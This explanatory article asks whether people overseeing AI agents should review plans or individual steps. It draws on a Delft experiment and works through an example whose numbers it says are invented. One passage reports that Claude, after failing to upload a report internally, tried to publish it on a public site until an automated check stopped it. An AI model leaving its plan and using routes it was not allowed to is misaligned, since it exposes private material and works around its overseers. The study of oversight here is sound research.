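If people reject 39% of plans and only 3% of actions, it seems they should focus on reviewing plans. Plans are also short, written in ordinary language, and available before the agent has done anything. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. People may want a different approach, or may change their minds once they see the work laid out. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

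*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that varied the two kinds of control independently. The researchers asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan before it began, while others had to accept the plan. Within each group, some could check and correct each step, while others had to accept the result. The table shows how often the agent did the task correctly, on average and for three of the tasks.

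| What the person controlled | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarms | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Steps only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and steps | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Neither editing the plan nor intervening while the agent worked made a reliable difference overall, because each helped with one kind of mistake. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless someone edited the plan. The trip plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could fix only while it was working. The alarm plan was also correct, and people's edits to it did harm.

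People were also poor at recognising flawed plans. Three of the six original plans had faults, but only about 13% of participants who couldn't edit the plans said they didn't trust the faulty ones to work. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' plausibility. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve people's judgement, and control over either stage made the work more demanding and people less confident.

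Agents also failed with good plans. In 717 cases the agent's plan had no faults, but in 235 of them, about a third, it still got the wrong result. Today's agents are much more reliable, but they can still depart from a sensible plan when something unexpected happens. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but the automated check stopped it. Publishing the report publicly wasn't in the plan, so reading the plan beforehand would not have revealed it.

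As a rough example, suppose the agent does 100 jobs of 40 steps each for the employee. In 20 jobs the plan is wrong (for instance, it has the agent email a client who should get a call), and each wrong plan does 5 points of harm. In two other jobs, one step goes badly wrong, such as sending a client the internal budget, and does 50 points of harm. Wrong plans and wrong steps then do 100 points of harm each in total.

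This example assumes that reading a plan takes two minutes, a prompt six seconds and an email 30 seconds. It also assumes that an automated check stops 85% of the harmful steps, and that half of the harm it misses is in emails. All the numbers in the example are invented except two detection rates from the experiments, which were 13% for plans in Delft and 14% for Anthropic's testers.

| What she reviews | Share of mistakes she catches | Harm avoided | Harm avoided per hour |
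|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan, carefully | 50% | 50 | 15 |
| Every plan, as in Delft | 13% | 13 | 3.9 |
| Every step, with no automated check | 14% | 14 | 2.1 |
| Every step the check allows | 14% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Only the emails the check allows | 50% | 3.75 | 4.5 |

Reviewing plans is better than reviewing every step in each case, but it is much better only if she is good at spotting a bad plan. With an automated check in place, approving every step is nearly worthless, while approving the few steps that reach another person is still worth her time. The result would change if the steps were more dangerous. One wrong step by an agent that controls a chemical plant could do so much damage that even a weak second check would be worthwhile.

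The most important unknown is how well people judge plans for their own work. The Delft participants had no real money or travel at stake and had not set the goals themselves. The employee knows her client and what she wants from the conversation, so she ought to judge a plan better than they did. Nobody has yet tested this by planting flawed plans among real users' projects, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands among its testers.

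On current evidence, she should ask the agent for a plan, let an automated check handle the file reading and scheduling, and require her approval for anything that goes to the client. Reading "email the client about the delay" in the plan may also remind her that this client wanted to hear bad news by phone. If she sees only the finished email, she is more likely to check its wording than to reconsider whether to send it.
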